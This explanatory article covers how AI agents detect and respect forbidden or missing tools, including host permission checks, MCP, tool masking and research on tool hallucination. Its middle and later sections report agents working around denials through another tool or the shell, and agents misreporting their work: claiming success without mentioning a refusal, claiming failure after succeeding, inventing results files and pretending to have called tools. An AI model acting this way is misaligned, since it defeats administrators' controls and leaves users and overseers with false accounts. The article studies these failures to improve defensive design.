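# How language-model agents perceive and respect unavailable or forbidden actions

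## How a text-only agent learns what it may and may not do

A language-model agent is a language model that acts by repeatedly writing requests to use tools and reading the results. Its tools might search the web, edit files, send email or change who can open a document. A separate program, the host (also called a harness), runs the tools. It shows the model which tools are available, checks each request, executes it and returns the result as text. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two hosts used mainly for writing software.

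Agents often run into actions they cannot or must not take. The tool may be absent, the storage behind it may be down, an administrator may have forbidden the action, or the user may have just withdrawn permission. Trying a second tool is helpful if the first has crashed, but it breaches policy if someone has refused the action. The agent must identify the obstacle from text alone, so the wording matters a good deal.

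### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how Codex runs the exchange between model and tools, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives much the same account of Claude Code. One round goes like this:

1. The host assembles a prompt. It contains a list of tools (each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes), some standing instructions and the conversation so far.
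2. The model reads the prompt and writes either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
3. The host checks the call against its rules.
4. If the call passes, the host executes it. If not, the host executes nothing and writes a refusal.
5. Either way, the host adds a text called the tool result to the conversation and sends the whole thing back to the model.

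The check in step 3 can have several stages. According to Anthropic, Claude Code first runs any scripts the developer has attached. It then applies, in order, the rules that deny calls, the rules that require asking the user, the session's general permission mode (in one mode, a second model reviews the call), and the rules that allow calls. Finally, it runs a function in the developer's own program. A deny rule still applies when an attached script has approved the call. The model that made the call takes no part in the check and receives only the result.

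A text-only agent learns what it can do only from the tool list, the surrounding instructions and messages, and the results of its earlier calls. Hosts differ in how much of this information they provide. Codex opens each conversation with a message that describes its sandbox (a restricted environment in which commands run), lists the folders the agent may write to, and explains when to ask the user for permission. The sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, so tools from other suppliers must provide their own safeguards.

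If the permissions change during a session, Codex adds a new message at the end of the prompt and leaves the old one in place. Bolin explains that this is for efficiency, because the model's provider can reuse earlier computation only while the beginning of the prompt stays identical, and changing the tool list prevents that reuse. The prompt can therefore contain two descriptions of the agent's permissions, and the agent must treat the later one as current. Once the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and a refusal from early in the session can then guide the agent only if the shorter version preserves it.

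Many tools come from outside the host. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting them. A server offers tools, and a client inside the host fetches the server's list and forwards the model's calls. MCP's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification on this exchange, allows the list to change over time and to depend on the caller's authorisation, so two users of one server can see different tools. When a tool fails, the server returns an ordinary result with the flag isError set to true and a text about the problem, and the client should pass this on so that the model can correct itself. A call to an unknown tool instead produces a protocol error, which the client may pass on or withhold. MCP's *Errors*, a page for developers, however, describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees".

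The isError flag shows that a call failed but not why, so a refusal and a crash can both arrive with it set to true. *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) examined three hosts and found that in all three, denials reach the model in the same form as technical errors.

### One request, six cases

Suppose a user asks an agent to move the file budget.xlsx from the drafts folder to the board-papers folder. The table shows the text the agent might read in six situations and the response that fits each.

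| Case | What the agent reads | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Success | "Moved drafts/budget.xlsx to board-papers/budget.xlsx." | Report the move. |
| Fault: a technical failure of a permitted action | "Error: move_file failed. Storage is temporarily unavailable." | Retry, or reach the same result with another permitted tool. |
| Denial: a refusal because a policy or permission forbids the call | "Denied by policy: drafts may not go into board-papers." | Stop trying to put the file there, with any tool, and tell the user about the refusal. |
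| Missing tool: the task needs a tool that is not on the list | A tool list that offers list_files and read_file, and nothing that moves or writes files | Tell the user that no available tool can move the file. |
| Revocation: withdrawal of a tool or permission during the session | After earlier moves have worked: "Permissions have changed. move_file is no longer available." | Stop using the tool, and tell the user that this file has not moved. |
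| Stated limit: a prohibition in words, with nothing to block the action | In the project's instruction file: "Nothing goes into board-papers until Finance has signed it off." The move_file tool still works. | Leave the file where it is and ask whether Finance has signed it off. |

Agents need to handle faults a little more carefully than the table suggests. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) separates transient errors, which should clear if the agent repeats the same call, from fixable ones, which name a value the agent should correct before calling again. The paper also cautions that a timeout alone does not establish that the action didn't happen. If move_file times out, the file may already be in board-papers, so a sensible agent looks there before trying again. This check matters much more for a payment or an email.

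After a denial, the agent has to think about the effect, meaning the change in the world that the policy governs. Lian and colleagues point out that moving, copying and rewriting a file can all place it in the same folder. They argue that a denial should cover the effect whichever tool produces it, so an agent that reads the refusal in the table and then tries a copying tool has gone around the policy. Anthropic says that after a denial Claude typically tries "a different approach" or reports that it could not proceed. Whether a different approach is acceptable depends on what it achieves. Here, saving a note for the Finance team would be acceptable, but getting the budget into board-papers by other means would not.

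An agent may not know why a tool is missing. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes it from the model's view, while a narrower rule leaves the tool visible and blocks the matching calls. An agent that sees no move_file on its list therefore cannot tell whether nobody supplied the tool or someone deliberately removed it. If the list also included a copying tool, using it instead would be resourceful in the first case but would work around a restriction in the second. A host that wants to forbid an effect would therefore do well to state the prohibition in words too.

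A model may or may not be told when a permission is revoked. Codex announces changed permissions in a new message. An MCP server can send a notification that its tool list has changed, but the notification goes to the client, and the model learns of it only if the host updates the list or adds a message. Otherwise, the first sign is a failed call to a tool that worked earlier, which looks much like a fault.

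The stated limit is the only one of the six cases in which the loop gives no feedback. If the agent ignores the instruction file, it gets the same success message as in the first row, so neither the agent nor a user who read only the results could tell from them that it had broken a rule.

### When the error gives no reason

Suppose the agent's call returns only "Error: read-only file system". A faulty disk can cause that message, and so can an administrator who has deliberately locked the folder. Researchers disagree about what the agent should do next.

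In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) in effect treat finding another permitted way to do a task as success. They ran twelve combinations of model and host on 89 programming tasks while the operating system restricted network access, writing to system folders and administrator privileges. The agents were not told about the policy and encountered it only as bare runtime errors. An agent passed if it completed the task within the restrictions. The researchers widened some of the automatic checks because agents had built a required tool in their own workspace, which the original check did not cover. That correction raised the success rate on one task from 0 to 80.6%.

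Other test designers classify failures differently. Woo and colleagues class a permission denial as unrecoverable, so the agent should stop and tell the user, but they don't set a single right response to errors such as a missing file. Lian and colleagues mark the correct behaviour as unclear whenever a failure comes without a reason. They also note that another benchmark, Bench2Robust, includes an access error among its failures and scores switching to an equivalent tool as the correct recovery. An agent trained to do well on that benchmark could learn to switch tools after an access error, which Lian and colleagues count as a bypass.

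The grading rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) offer a way to narrow the disagreement. The grader checks whether the instructions, the user's messages or any list of protected files that the agent opened identified the file as protected. This separates an agent that knew about the protection from one that got a "Permission denied" error without seeing a policy. Checking the permissions and diagnosing the problem do not count as circumvention, but changing the permissions on a protected file does, even if the user wrote a general "go ahead" before anyone knew about the lock.

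It also helps to ask what effect the error blocks. In the experiments of Davidovich and colleagues, the restriction protected system folders and the user wanted a working tool, so building the tool elsewhere satisfied the user and left the folders alone. In the budget example, somebody may have meant to keep the file out of board-papers, and using a second tool to put it there would defeat the restriction. The agent cannot be sure from the message. It can look for a reason at no risk, and if it finds none, asking the user does less harm than a wrong guess in either direction. Asking is less useful when the agent runs overnight with nobody to answer. The best it can do then is probably to finish the rest of the task and explain why it left this step undone.

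### Enforcement and understanding

Each of these cases raises the questions of whether anything enforces the limit and whether the agent understands it. Understanding here means only that the agent's next action fits the reason for the limit.

The host or the operating system applies an enforced limit whatever the model decides, while a stated limit exists only in words. Anthropic says that in Claude Code the program, not the model, enforces permission rules, and that written instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" but do not change what the program allows. The two kinds of limit can be combined, as when the host blocks an action and an instruction explains the block.

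Whether a rule is enforced and whether it is explained to the agent vary independently. *Permission Denied* is a case of full enforcement with no explanation. An agent that leaves the budget in drafts because of one line in an instruction file has been given the rule, but nothing enforces it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compares a written rules file with an enforced gate for coding agents. Agents behind the gate tried to cross it in 5 of 90 steps, and all five attempts came from the OpenCode host paired with a DeepSeek model. The gate stopped every attempt, so a count of successful crossings would not have shown any difference between that pairing and the others.

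An agent's understanding of a refusal matters even when the forbidden action is reliably blocked, in part because an agent that misunderstands can waste work. Under Davidovich and colleagues' strictest policy, the average cost per task rose by between 16% and 167%, depending on the model and host, and success fell by 7 to 18 percentage points. Part of this comes from the restrictions themselves, since an agent that cannot install software in the usual place has to build it some other way. But agents also kept attempting blocked operations, with an average of 10.5 refusals in runs that hit the network block. On the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, while the share that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%.

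Woo and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of understanding, because they kept the enforcement fixed and changed only the message. Their coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. When it received only the plain error, it made an average of 7.7 requests with one model and 3.8 with the other. When a new message included a note that retrying could not help and that the agent should tell the user, it made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs, though this is a small sample (six tasks for each of two models).

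Enforcement also has gaps, because a rule usually covers only the routes its author thought of. Anthropic warns that a Claude Code rule against a shell command matches the command's text but not the same program in a different form, so it "isn't a security boundary around the program". It recommends a sandbox when the restriction has to hold. An agent that understands the denial won't use the gap, but one that mistakes the denial for a technical problem may do so without intending to evade the rule, since it should look for another way after a fault.

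Agents can also mislead users about what happened. In the plain-error runs of Woo and colleagues, the agent wrote a results file in 33% of runs with one model and 50% with the other. The service had never released the data, so enforcement had protected it, but the user was left with a file of invented results. Lian and colleagues found misleading reports of both success and failure when they asked agents to put a customer list into a folder that an outside vendor collects every night. In nine of ten runs with one model, after a denial that suggested another tool, the agent got the file into the folder by a route the block did not cover and reported success without mentioning the refusal. In a run with a different model, the agent copied the file successfully but told the user that it could not, so the user would have believed the list was safe when the vendor could still collect it.

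## Removing, labelling or masking tools before the agent acts

An agent reads a refusal only after it has tried something. A host can also step in earlier by changing which tools the agent sees or which tool names it can write. Suppose an administrator decides that the agent with the budget file may not use move_file at all. The host can implement that decision in four ways.

| Design | What the model sees | What it costs | How it fails |
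|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion: the host leaves the definition out of the tool list | A list without move_file | Almost nothing at the start of a session, but a slower and dearer round if the list changes later | The agent cannot tell a ban from a gap in its tools, and may look for a substitute |
| Label: the host keeps the definition and adds a note | move_file, marked "disabled by the administrator" | Space in the prompt on every round | The agent may ignore the note, and the call works unless something else blocks it |
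| Mask: the host keeps the definition but prevents the model from writing the name | move_file, apparently usable | Space in the prompt, plus control over how the model generates text | The model moves to its next choice without learning of any ban |
| Refusal at call time: the host changes nothing until the agent tries the tool | move_file, apparently usable, and then a refusal | Space in the prompt, plus at least one wasted call | The agent may take the refusal for a fault |

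Hosts can combine these, for instance by deleting a tool and also mentioning the ban in the standing instructions.

### Deleting the definition or refusing the call

Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, uses deletion and refusal in the same way as Claude Code. A deny rule for a whole tool hides the tool, while a narrower rule blocks only the matching calls. According to Google's *Policy engine*, an author narrows a rule by adding a pattern for the tool's arguments, and each rule specifies one of three decisions: allow, deny or ask the user.

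According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, Copilot CLI has one setting for which tools are shown to the model and another for which tools it has permission to use, so a user can forbid a tool but leave it visible. GitHub's reason for hiding tools is that a model shown a forbidden tool may try to use it, "only to be denied", which wastes an interaction.

Google calls deleting a tool "more secure" and says it also saves space in the prompt, though the saving is modest for a single tool. OpenAI's guide to tool calling explains that tool definitions go into the system message, where they use up the model's limited context and count towards the bill. It suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn. Deletion gives more security against use of that tool, but not always against the action itself, because another tool may be able to do the same thing.

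Deleting a tool also removes the usual chance to explain why it is forbidden. A deny rule in Gemini CLI can include a message, which goes to both the model and the user when the rule blocks a call. One of Google's examples attaches "This server is not trusted by the admin" to a rule that denies every tool from one MCP server. A rule that broad hides the tools from the model, so the model would presumably get the message only if it called one of them anyway. An administrator who wants the agent to know the reason has to put it elsewhere in the prompt.

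Refusing a tool call when the agent makes it allows much finer rules, which are easier to get wrong. Bell Main (2026), in *Claude Code deny rules*, describes a project with two code repositories, each containing a folder called "content". A rule in the first repository barred Claude Code's editing tools from that repository's folder. But the rule's path was relative to the current directory, so when the session moved to the second repository, the rule blocked the second folder, where the work had to happen, and stopped protecting the first. The agent reported the refusal and made the same change through the shell. Later it used the shell to get around the rule again, then stopped and admitted that it should have asked first.

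A broad rule can also fail to apply to the tools it targets. Google warns that Gemini CLI can misread the identity of an MCP server whose name contains an underscore, and security rules may then "fail silently". The model could still see and call tools that the administrator believed were hidden.

### Labelling a tool as disabled

Labelling is the only one of the four designs that can tell the agent why a tool is unavailable before it acts. A label could read "storage is down until 14:00" or "the administrator has disabled this tool". The agent can wait out an outage or find another route. If the administrator has disabled the tool, the agent should go back to the user, and it can do so before starting a job it cannot finish.

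In *MCP*, a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, one contributor suggests the design as a stopgap for hosts that do not notice when a server adds tools. The server would register every tool at the start and mark some as "currently unavailable", which the contributor calls "degraded but discoverable".

Labelling a tool as forbidden does not block calls to it, so the system must also refuse those calls if the ban has to hold. The contributor proposes marking tools with annotation flags, which are optional fields that describe a tool's behaviour. However, the Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so a host has good reason to disregard them. The tool's description is a better place for the label because the model reads it.

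### Masking the tool's name

A language model writes one token (a short piece of text) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a score, z, and the software that runs the model turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here exp(z) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power z, and the sum runs over all the options. Masking sets the score of a forbidden option to minus infinity. Since exp(−∞) is zero, the option's probability becomes exactly zero. The other probabilities must still add up to one, so each of them grows by the same factor:

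p′ᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − m)

where m is the probability that the masked options had before.

This example assumes that the model must choose between three tools and that each tool name is a single token. The scores are invented.

| Tool | Score | Probability before | Probability with move_file masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| move_file | 2 | 66.5% | 0% |
| copy_file | 1 | 24.5% | 73.1% |
| ask_user | 0 | 9.0% | 26.9% |

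The mask completely prevents the agent from calling move_file, but the agent will now probably copy the budget into board-papers instead. Masking leaves the ratios between the remaining options unchanged (copying is still 2.7 times as likely as asking), so most of the probability removed from move_file goes to the option that was already second most likely. When the effect itself is forbidden, that option is quite likely to be the nearest workaround. If ask_user were not on the list and the host required a tool call, copy_file would have a probability of 100%.

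The technique is older than language-model agents. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, researchers call it invalid-action masking. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go, gave illegal moves a probability of zero and rescaled the probabilities of the legal ones. Text adventure games raised a similar problem, since a player can type anything and the game can process very little of it. TextWorld, a toolkit that Microsoft released in 2018 for training agents on such games, can supply a list of admissible commands, those the game will accept at that moment, so that an agent can pick one instead of composing its own.

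Masking suits games such as chess, where the rules determine which moves are possible and an illegal move can't be made another way. On a computer, there are usually several ways to put a file in a folder, so masking one tool may not prevent an agent from doing it.

Manus, a company that makes a general-purpose agent, applied the idea to tool calls. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025) describes how separate software in its system tracks the stage of the task and decides which tools the model may choose. Tool names usually take several tokens, so Manus gives related tools the same prefix, such as "browser" for browser tools and "shell" for command-line tools. The host can then write the start of the model's reply, up to and including "browser", and let the model complete the name. If the host stops earlier, it can require a tool call without specifying which tool, or leave the model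 free to reply in words. Manus also uses these controls to make the agent answer a new message from the user before doing anything else.

OpenAI offers similar control through its allowed_tools setting. With each request, the developer sends the full list of tools and a shorter list of those the model may call for that request. This resembles masking because the prompt still describes tools that the model cannot use.

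Both methods work on whole tools. The name move_file is the same whatever the destination folder, so a mask on tool names cannot forbid moves into board-papers while allowing moves elsewhere. That rule requires checking the call's arguments.

### What a change to the tool list costs

The main practical argument against deleting tools in the middle of a session is that it disrupts caching. Codex protects its cache by adding new messages instead of editing old ones. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that Claude Code protects its cache by ordering the prompt from what changes least to what changes most: the core instructions and tool definitions, then the project's instructions, then the conversation. Deleting a tool definition changes text at the front of the prompt, so the provider has to process the whole conversation again.

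Ji reports that with Claude Sonnet in mid-2025, a million input tokens cost $0.30 if cached and $3 if not. A prompt of 100,000 tokens would therefore cost 3 cents to reread from the cache and 30 cents to process afresh. Deleting one tool would add about 27 cents and slow one reply, after which the new prompt would be cached. But an average Manus task takes around 50 tool calls, and a host that changed the tool list before every call would pay the full price each time. Caching is thus a strong reason to avoid changing the list constantly, but it does little to justify leaving a forbidden tool in place.

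Alternatives to deleting a tool can also invalidate part of the prompt cache. If a host adds a label to a tool's description halfway through a session, it changes the same early text as a deletion would. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching*, changing tool_choice, the setting in its programming interface that governs whether and how the model must use tools, preserves the cached tool definitions but not the cached messages. In a long session, the messages may well be most of the prompt.

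Anthropic and OpenAI both offer tool search, which avoids much of the problem. The host keeps most definitions out of the opening list, and the model searches for a tool when it needs one. Anthropic's version then adds the definition to the conversation without changing the earlier text. With tool search, a tool may also be missing because the agent hasn't looked for it yet.

Tool search also affects what happens when a user denies a whole tool partway through a session. When tool search is on, which is the default with supported models, Anthropic says that Claude can no longer call the tool but the definitions in the request don't change. The agent may therefore still see a tool it can't use. When tool search is off, Claude Code removes the definition despite the cost.

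### Withdrawing a tool during a session

Suppose an administrator withdraws move_file after the agent has used it to move ten files. The conversation still contains the ten calls and their reports of success. Ji warns that a model "gets confused" when its history refers to tools that the current list does not define, and that it may then write badly formed calls or invent actions. The ten successful moves also form a repeated pattern, and Ji observes that models tend to imitate such patterns in their context, as when Manus falls into a rhythm while reviewing a batch of 20 résumés.

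Refusing a call to move_file has an advantage over silently removing the tool, because the refusal stays in the conversation history. Ji recommends leaving failed actions there, since a model that can see a failure is less likely to repeat it. If the tool is silently removed, the history contains only the successful calls.

The agent may also never hear of the change. In the July 2026 version of MCP, as described in Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) and the specification's page on tools, news of a withdrawn tool travels like this:

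1. The server declares that it can announce changes to its tool list.
2. The client subscribes to those announcements.
3. When the list changes, the server sends a notification that the list is different, without details.
4. The client requests the list again.
5. The host updates the model's tool list or adds a message about the change.

A notification that the tool list has changed can fail at almost any of these steps. A server must not send a type of notification that the client has not requested, so a client that never subscribes receives nothing. Even for a subscribed client, the specification says only that it "should" get the notification. A client may also receive the notification and ignore it. In the *MCP* thread, a user whose server started with one tool and later added a second reported that Cursor's command-line agent ignored the notification until the user restarted the session.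 The user had seen the same behaviour in Claude Code. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, a change to the code editor Zed, records an equivalent fault with removed or modified tools, which had previously stayed in their old state until a restart.

The host may hold back a change to the tool list to protect the cache. For example, when Claude Code uses tool search for a session's MCP tools, it keeps the tool list from the first request for the whole conversation, even if a server disconnects.

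Clients now have a second way to find out that a tool has been withdrawn. Model Context Protocol (2026), in its list of changes since November 2025, requires servers to state how long each tool list stays fresh. The specification's example uses five minutes, so a client that relied on this alone could keep offering a withdrawn tool for up to five minutes.

The same version restricts how a server may withdraw a tool. For callers with the same authorisation, the tool list must not differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request. A server therefore cannot drop move_file from one session's list because the agent misused it. It has to reduce that user's authorisation or refuse the calls.

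If the agent calls a withdrawn tool, the error may mislead it. The MCP server of BigCommerce, an online-shop platform, returns an error titled "Method Not Found". BigCommerce tells developers that this is neither an authorisation failure nor a server error, and that the usual cause is a change in permissions, feature flags or configuration. MCP's own example has a different error code and the text "Unknown tool". Either message implies that the tool does not exist, although the agent used it a moment ago and the real reason may be that somebody withdrew permission.

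BigCommerce suggests fetching a new tool list and comparing it with the old one. A host could write the difference into the conversation, which would tell the agent that move_file is gone but not why. According to an Anthropic page from September 2026, an MCP server can disconnect without any action by the user, for instance because its process has stopped or its connection has expired. Since a tool can disappear from the list because of a fault or a revocation, whoever withdraws a tool has to give the reason.

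### Choosing a design

Ji writes that Manus's experiments "suggest a clear rule", which is to avoid adding or removing tools during a task unless absolutely necessary. Schmid (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reports that by December 2025 Manus had moved beyond Ji's original post in several respects, including how it manages the agent's available actions. Ji's post gives no error rates for deletion or masking, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was. GitHub likewise gives no figure for the interactions that hiding a tool saves. The case on cost is solid because anyone can calculate it from the prices, but the claims about behaviour rest on engineers' experience, not on a controlled comparison of the four designs.

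Woo and colleagues kept the enforcement fixed and varied only the message after a refusal. A similar experiment would work here. Researchers would give the same agents the same tasks with move_file deleted, labelled, masked or refused, and count how often each agent copied the file instead and how often it told the user about the ban.

Until someone reports such results, the choice has to rest on how the designs work. If a ban exists before the session starts, deleting the tool and explaining its absence in a sentence of the instructions adds little overhead and keeps the agent informed. For a revocation, it seems better to leave the definition alone, block the calls and add a message at the end of the conversation, much as Codex does when permissions change. This preserves the cache and tells the agent about the change. Masking fits best when a tool is merely unhelpful at the current stage,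 not forbidden, as Manus uses it. In that case, it does no harm if the model turns to its second choice.

### Why hiding a tool does not forbid the action

In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Greenberg retells a story that Michael Forrester of Accenture told at a conference. An employee wanted an agent to send email, but the company had not given it an email tool. The agent wrote a script that sent the message through the mail program on the employee's computer, using the employee's access. Forrester did not consider this a security violation, since the agent had used only what was already on an approved machine. Nobody had told the agent that it was forbidden to send email, and the lack of an email tool did not tell it so.

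A shell can replace many other tools because it runs arbitrary commands. Anthropic notes that restricting Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages does not keep the agent off the network if it can still use the shell. Masking has the same limitation, as do refusals that name a single tool.

Removing a tool can even leave the agent with more power over what the administrator wanted to protect. Greenberg recommends listing every route to an action and noting which identity each route presents to the receiving service. A dedicated email tool might sign in with an account that has very few permissions, while a script or browser session acts as the user, with all the user's permissions. If an administrator deletes the email tool but leaves the shell, the agent can still send email through the shell with the user's full permissions.

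Authorisation therefore has to be checked at a point that every route passes through, which for email is the mail service. The Model Context Protocol similarly requires servers to implement access controls, whatever their tool lists show. It advises that an identifier issued by a server, such as one for a shopping basket, is "a name, not a capability", so the server should check the caller's authorisation on every call. In the budget file example, the storage system should reject any write to board-papers from the agent's account, whether the request comes from move_file, a copying tool or the shell.

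## Calls to tools that do not exist and results the agent invents

Agents do not always report that a tool they need is missing. Suppose an agent is asked to move a budget file but has only list_files and read_file. It may call move_file anyway, even though that tool does not exist. It may also misuse a tool it has, for instance by calling read_file on the new location as if that would move the file. Or it may write "I have moved the budget to board-papers" without running any tool.

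These mistakes have different consequences. A host normally answers a call to an unknown tool with an error, so the agent loses little more than a round. A misused tool does run, which is harmless with read_file but might not be with a payment tool. An invented result is a message to the user, so the host has no call to check, and the user goes into the board meeting believing the file is there.

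Calls to non-existent tools and invented results are usually called tool hallucination. Some researchers also include the misuse of irrelevant tools, and *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the term to any call that assumes something false about the computer. It reports 9,595 such calls in 4,398 runs of a coding agent. In more than 85% of them, the agent was wrong about what the tool would find, because files, folders or Python code did not exist where the agent expected them. Only 14.7% concerned the format of the tools or the state of the editor.

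### Training for reasoning

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) asked whether making a model better at reasoning also makes it hallucinate tools more often. They released the paper in October 2025 and presented it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers often strengthen this ability through reinforcement learning that rewards correct outcomes.

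The researchers took 296 tools from an existing safety benchmark and had ChatGPT-4o write two requests for each. In the no-tool setting, the user asks for a tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the distractor setting, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has one tool that cannot do it. For example, a user wants to reroute a vehicle around roadworks, but the only tool recalibrates the vehicle's sensors. Reviewers removed requests that a model could answer from general knowledge, so the correct reply is to admit that the needed tool is missing. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the replies.

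Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, did badly even before any extra training. When a user told it to look up a restaurant with get_restaurant_address, it replied that it had used the tool and found the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

The researchers then trained this model with ReCall, a method that has the model think in writing and rewards it for solving artificial tasks with tools. Its average reward on such tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, but its hallucination rate rose from 34.8% to 90.2% in the no-tool setting and from 54.7% to 100% in the distractor setting. To test whether the model had simply picked up a habit of calling tools, they trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Both hallucination rates also rose after this training.

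They also compared existing models with counterparts that reason more. Some counterparts were trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning (distillation), some were separate "thinking" releases, and some were the same model with a thinking mode switched on.

| Model | Counterpart with more reasoning | No tool available | Only a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
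| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking mode on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking mode on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking release | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Thinking release | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | Thinking release | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

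The rate rose in every comparison, though by very different amounts.

### What changed inside the model, and what reduced the errors

Yin and colleagues compared the model's internal activations before and after the mathematics training, using a similarity score from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). For mathematics problems the score stayed above 0.9 in every layer, but for tool requests it fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers. They concluded that the training had disturbed the model's handling of tools in particular.

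Their own appendix weakens that explanation. In the model trained with ReCall, whose no-tool rate reached 90.2%, activations for tool requests and for mathematics problems drifted by about the same amount, to roughly 0.86–0.88 in the early layers. The effect therefore cannot require a drift specific to tools. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) nevertheless presents the drift as the mechanism, although Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a complete causal account.

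They also trained simple classifiers to tell correct replies from hallucinated ones using only the model's activations. Accuracy was highest, at a little over 64%, when the classifiers used the running total that each layer adds to, taken from the later layers. Guessing would give 50%, so the activations do carry some signal, but it is too weak to serve as an alarm.

The researchers tried two remedies on the ReCall model. Adding a sentence to the prompt that forbade tools not explicitly provided barely lowered the hallucination rates, to 87.5% and 98.9%. The second remedy was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. The preferred replies admitted that a tool was missing or, when it was available, called it correctly instead of refusing. DPO cut the rates to 55.8% and 71.4%, but the reward on tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.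 The model lost about half of what it had gained from ReCall training and still hallucinated more than it had before that training.

One DPO experiment on one 7-billion-parameter model is too little evidence for Yin and colleagues' conclusion that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", especially since they list several other methods they did not try.

### Is reasoning the cause?

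The training runs are good evidence that training can cause tool hallucination, since the researchers tested the same model before and after. ReCall lowered the model's scores on two tests of general instruction following by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and raised its score on a separate test of tool calling from 13.6 to 23.5. It is harder to say whether the reasoning caused the hallucination.

The most direct evidence comes from a second version of the ReCall training, with the same data, reward and settings, in which the model called tools without thinking first. Its no-tool rate rose only from 34.8% to 41.4%, compared with 90.2% for the model that had to think. But the model that didn't think also learned much less, with a final reward of 0.28 against 0.45. The thinking model may hallucinate more because it reasons, or because training changed it more. The researchers could help settle this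 by comparing the two models at equal reward, since they saved a copy of the thinking model every 100 steps.

The test design adds some uncertainty. In the distractor setting, reasoning models received a prompt to think and then call functions, while the others received a prompt only to call functions. Both prompts push the model to call something, even though the only tool is useless. In the no-tool setting, all models received the same prompt, but the user spoke of the tool as if it existed, and the grader counted any direct answer as a hallucination. That test may partly measure willingness to go along with the user.

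Switching a model's thinking mode on and off is a cleaner comparison in one respect, because the model stays the same. It also shows a smaller effect. Out of 296 no-tool requests, Qwen3-8B made about 12 errors with thinking off and 16 with it on, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its distractor errors rose sharply, from about 107 to 168, but Qwen3-32B's rose only from 138 to 150. The other pairs in the table differ in more than reasoning. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) notes that data, rewards and optimisation change together in similar comparisons.

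A rival explanation is that the reward discourages giving up. Training on solvable problems rewards right answers and never rewards "I can't do this", so a model may learn to always produce something. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that rewarding only outcomes during training raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds per task, more than the tasks reasonably needed. This explanation fits the mathematics result and the success of DPO, which did favour honest admissions. It does not explain why ReCall without thinking did so little harm under the same reward, unless the reason is again that the model learned less.

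Evidence from newer models is indirect. *HalluWorld* (2026) measured hallucination about a simulated grid world at several reasoning budgets, but did not include missing tools. GPT-5.5's error rate was 4.8% both with reasoning disabled and at the highest setting tested. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% to 8.1%, mostly because it made more errors on questions about cause and effect.

Some common recipes for reasoning training probably increase tool hallucination, but the experiments do not show that better reasoning inevitably increases it. The hallucination rate also depends heavily on the model. The thinking version of Kimi-K2 hallucinated in 4.4% of no-tool requests, far less often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did without any reasoning training.

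### How often models notice a missing tool

An earlier benchmark, *ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), used 700 examples to test whether models could judge if a task was solvable with the tools provided, plan a solution and work out which tools were missing. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45.3 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 37.0. The main source of error was judging whether a task was solvable.

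*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-TALMS, a test built from 906 real tools, all free web services that the researchers had checked were working. They wrote 575 tasks that the tools could solve, then made tools unavailable by deleting them from the list. The models therefore faced missing tools rather than faulty ones, although the paper also discusses server breakdowns. The researchers asked each model directly whether it had the right tools and counted both "no" and "I don't know" as noticing the problem.

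Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that something was missing in 70% of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did in 36%. GPT-4o noticed in 6%, Qwen-72B in 3%, and the smallest and largest Llama models in 2% each. When nothing was missing, every model answered "yes" at least 94% of the time, so most of them were evidently answering "yes" whatever the list contained. These models date from 2024, and current ones may well notice much more often. The direct question also gives the model a hint that an agent at work would not get.

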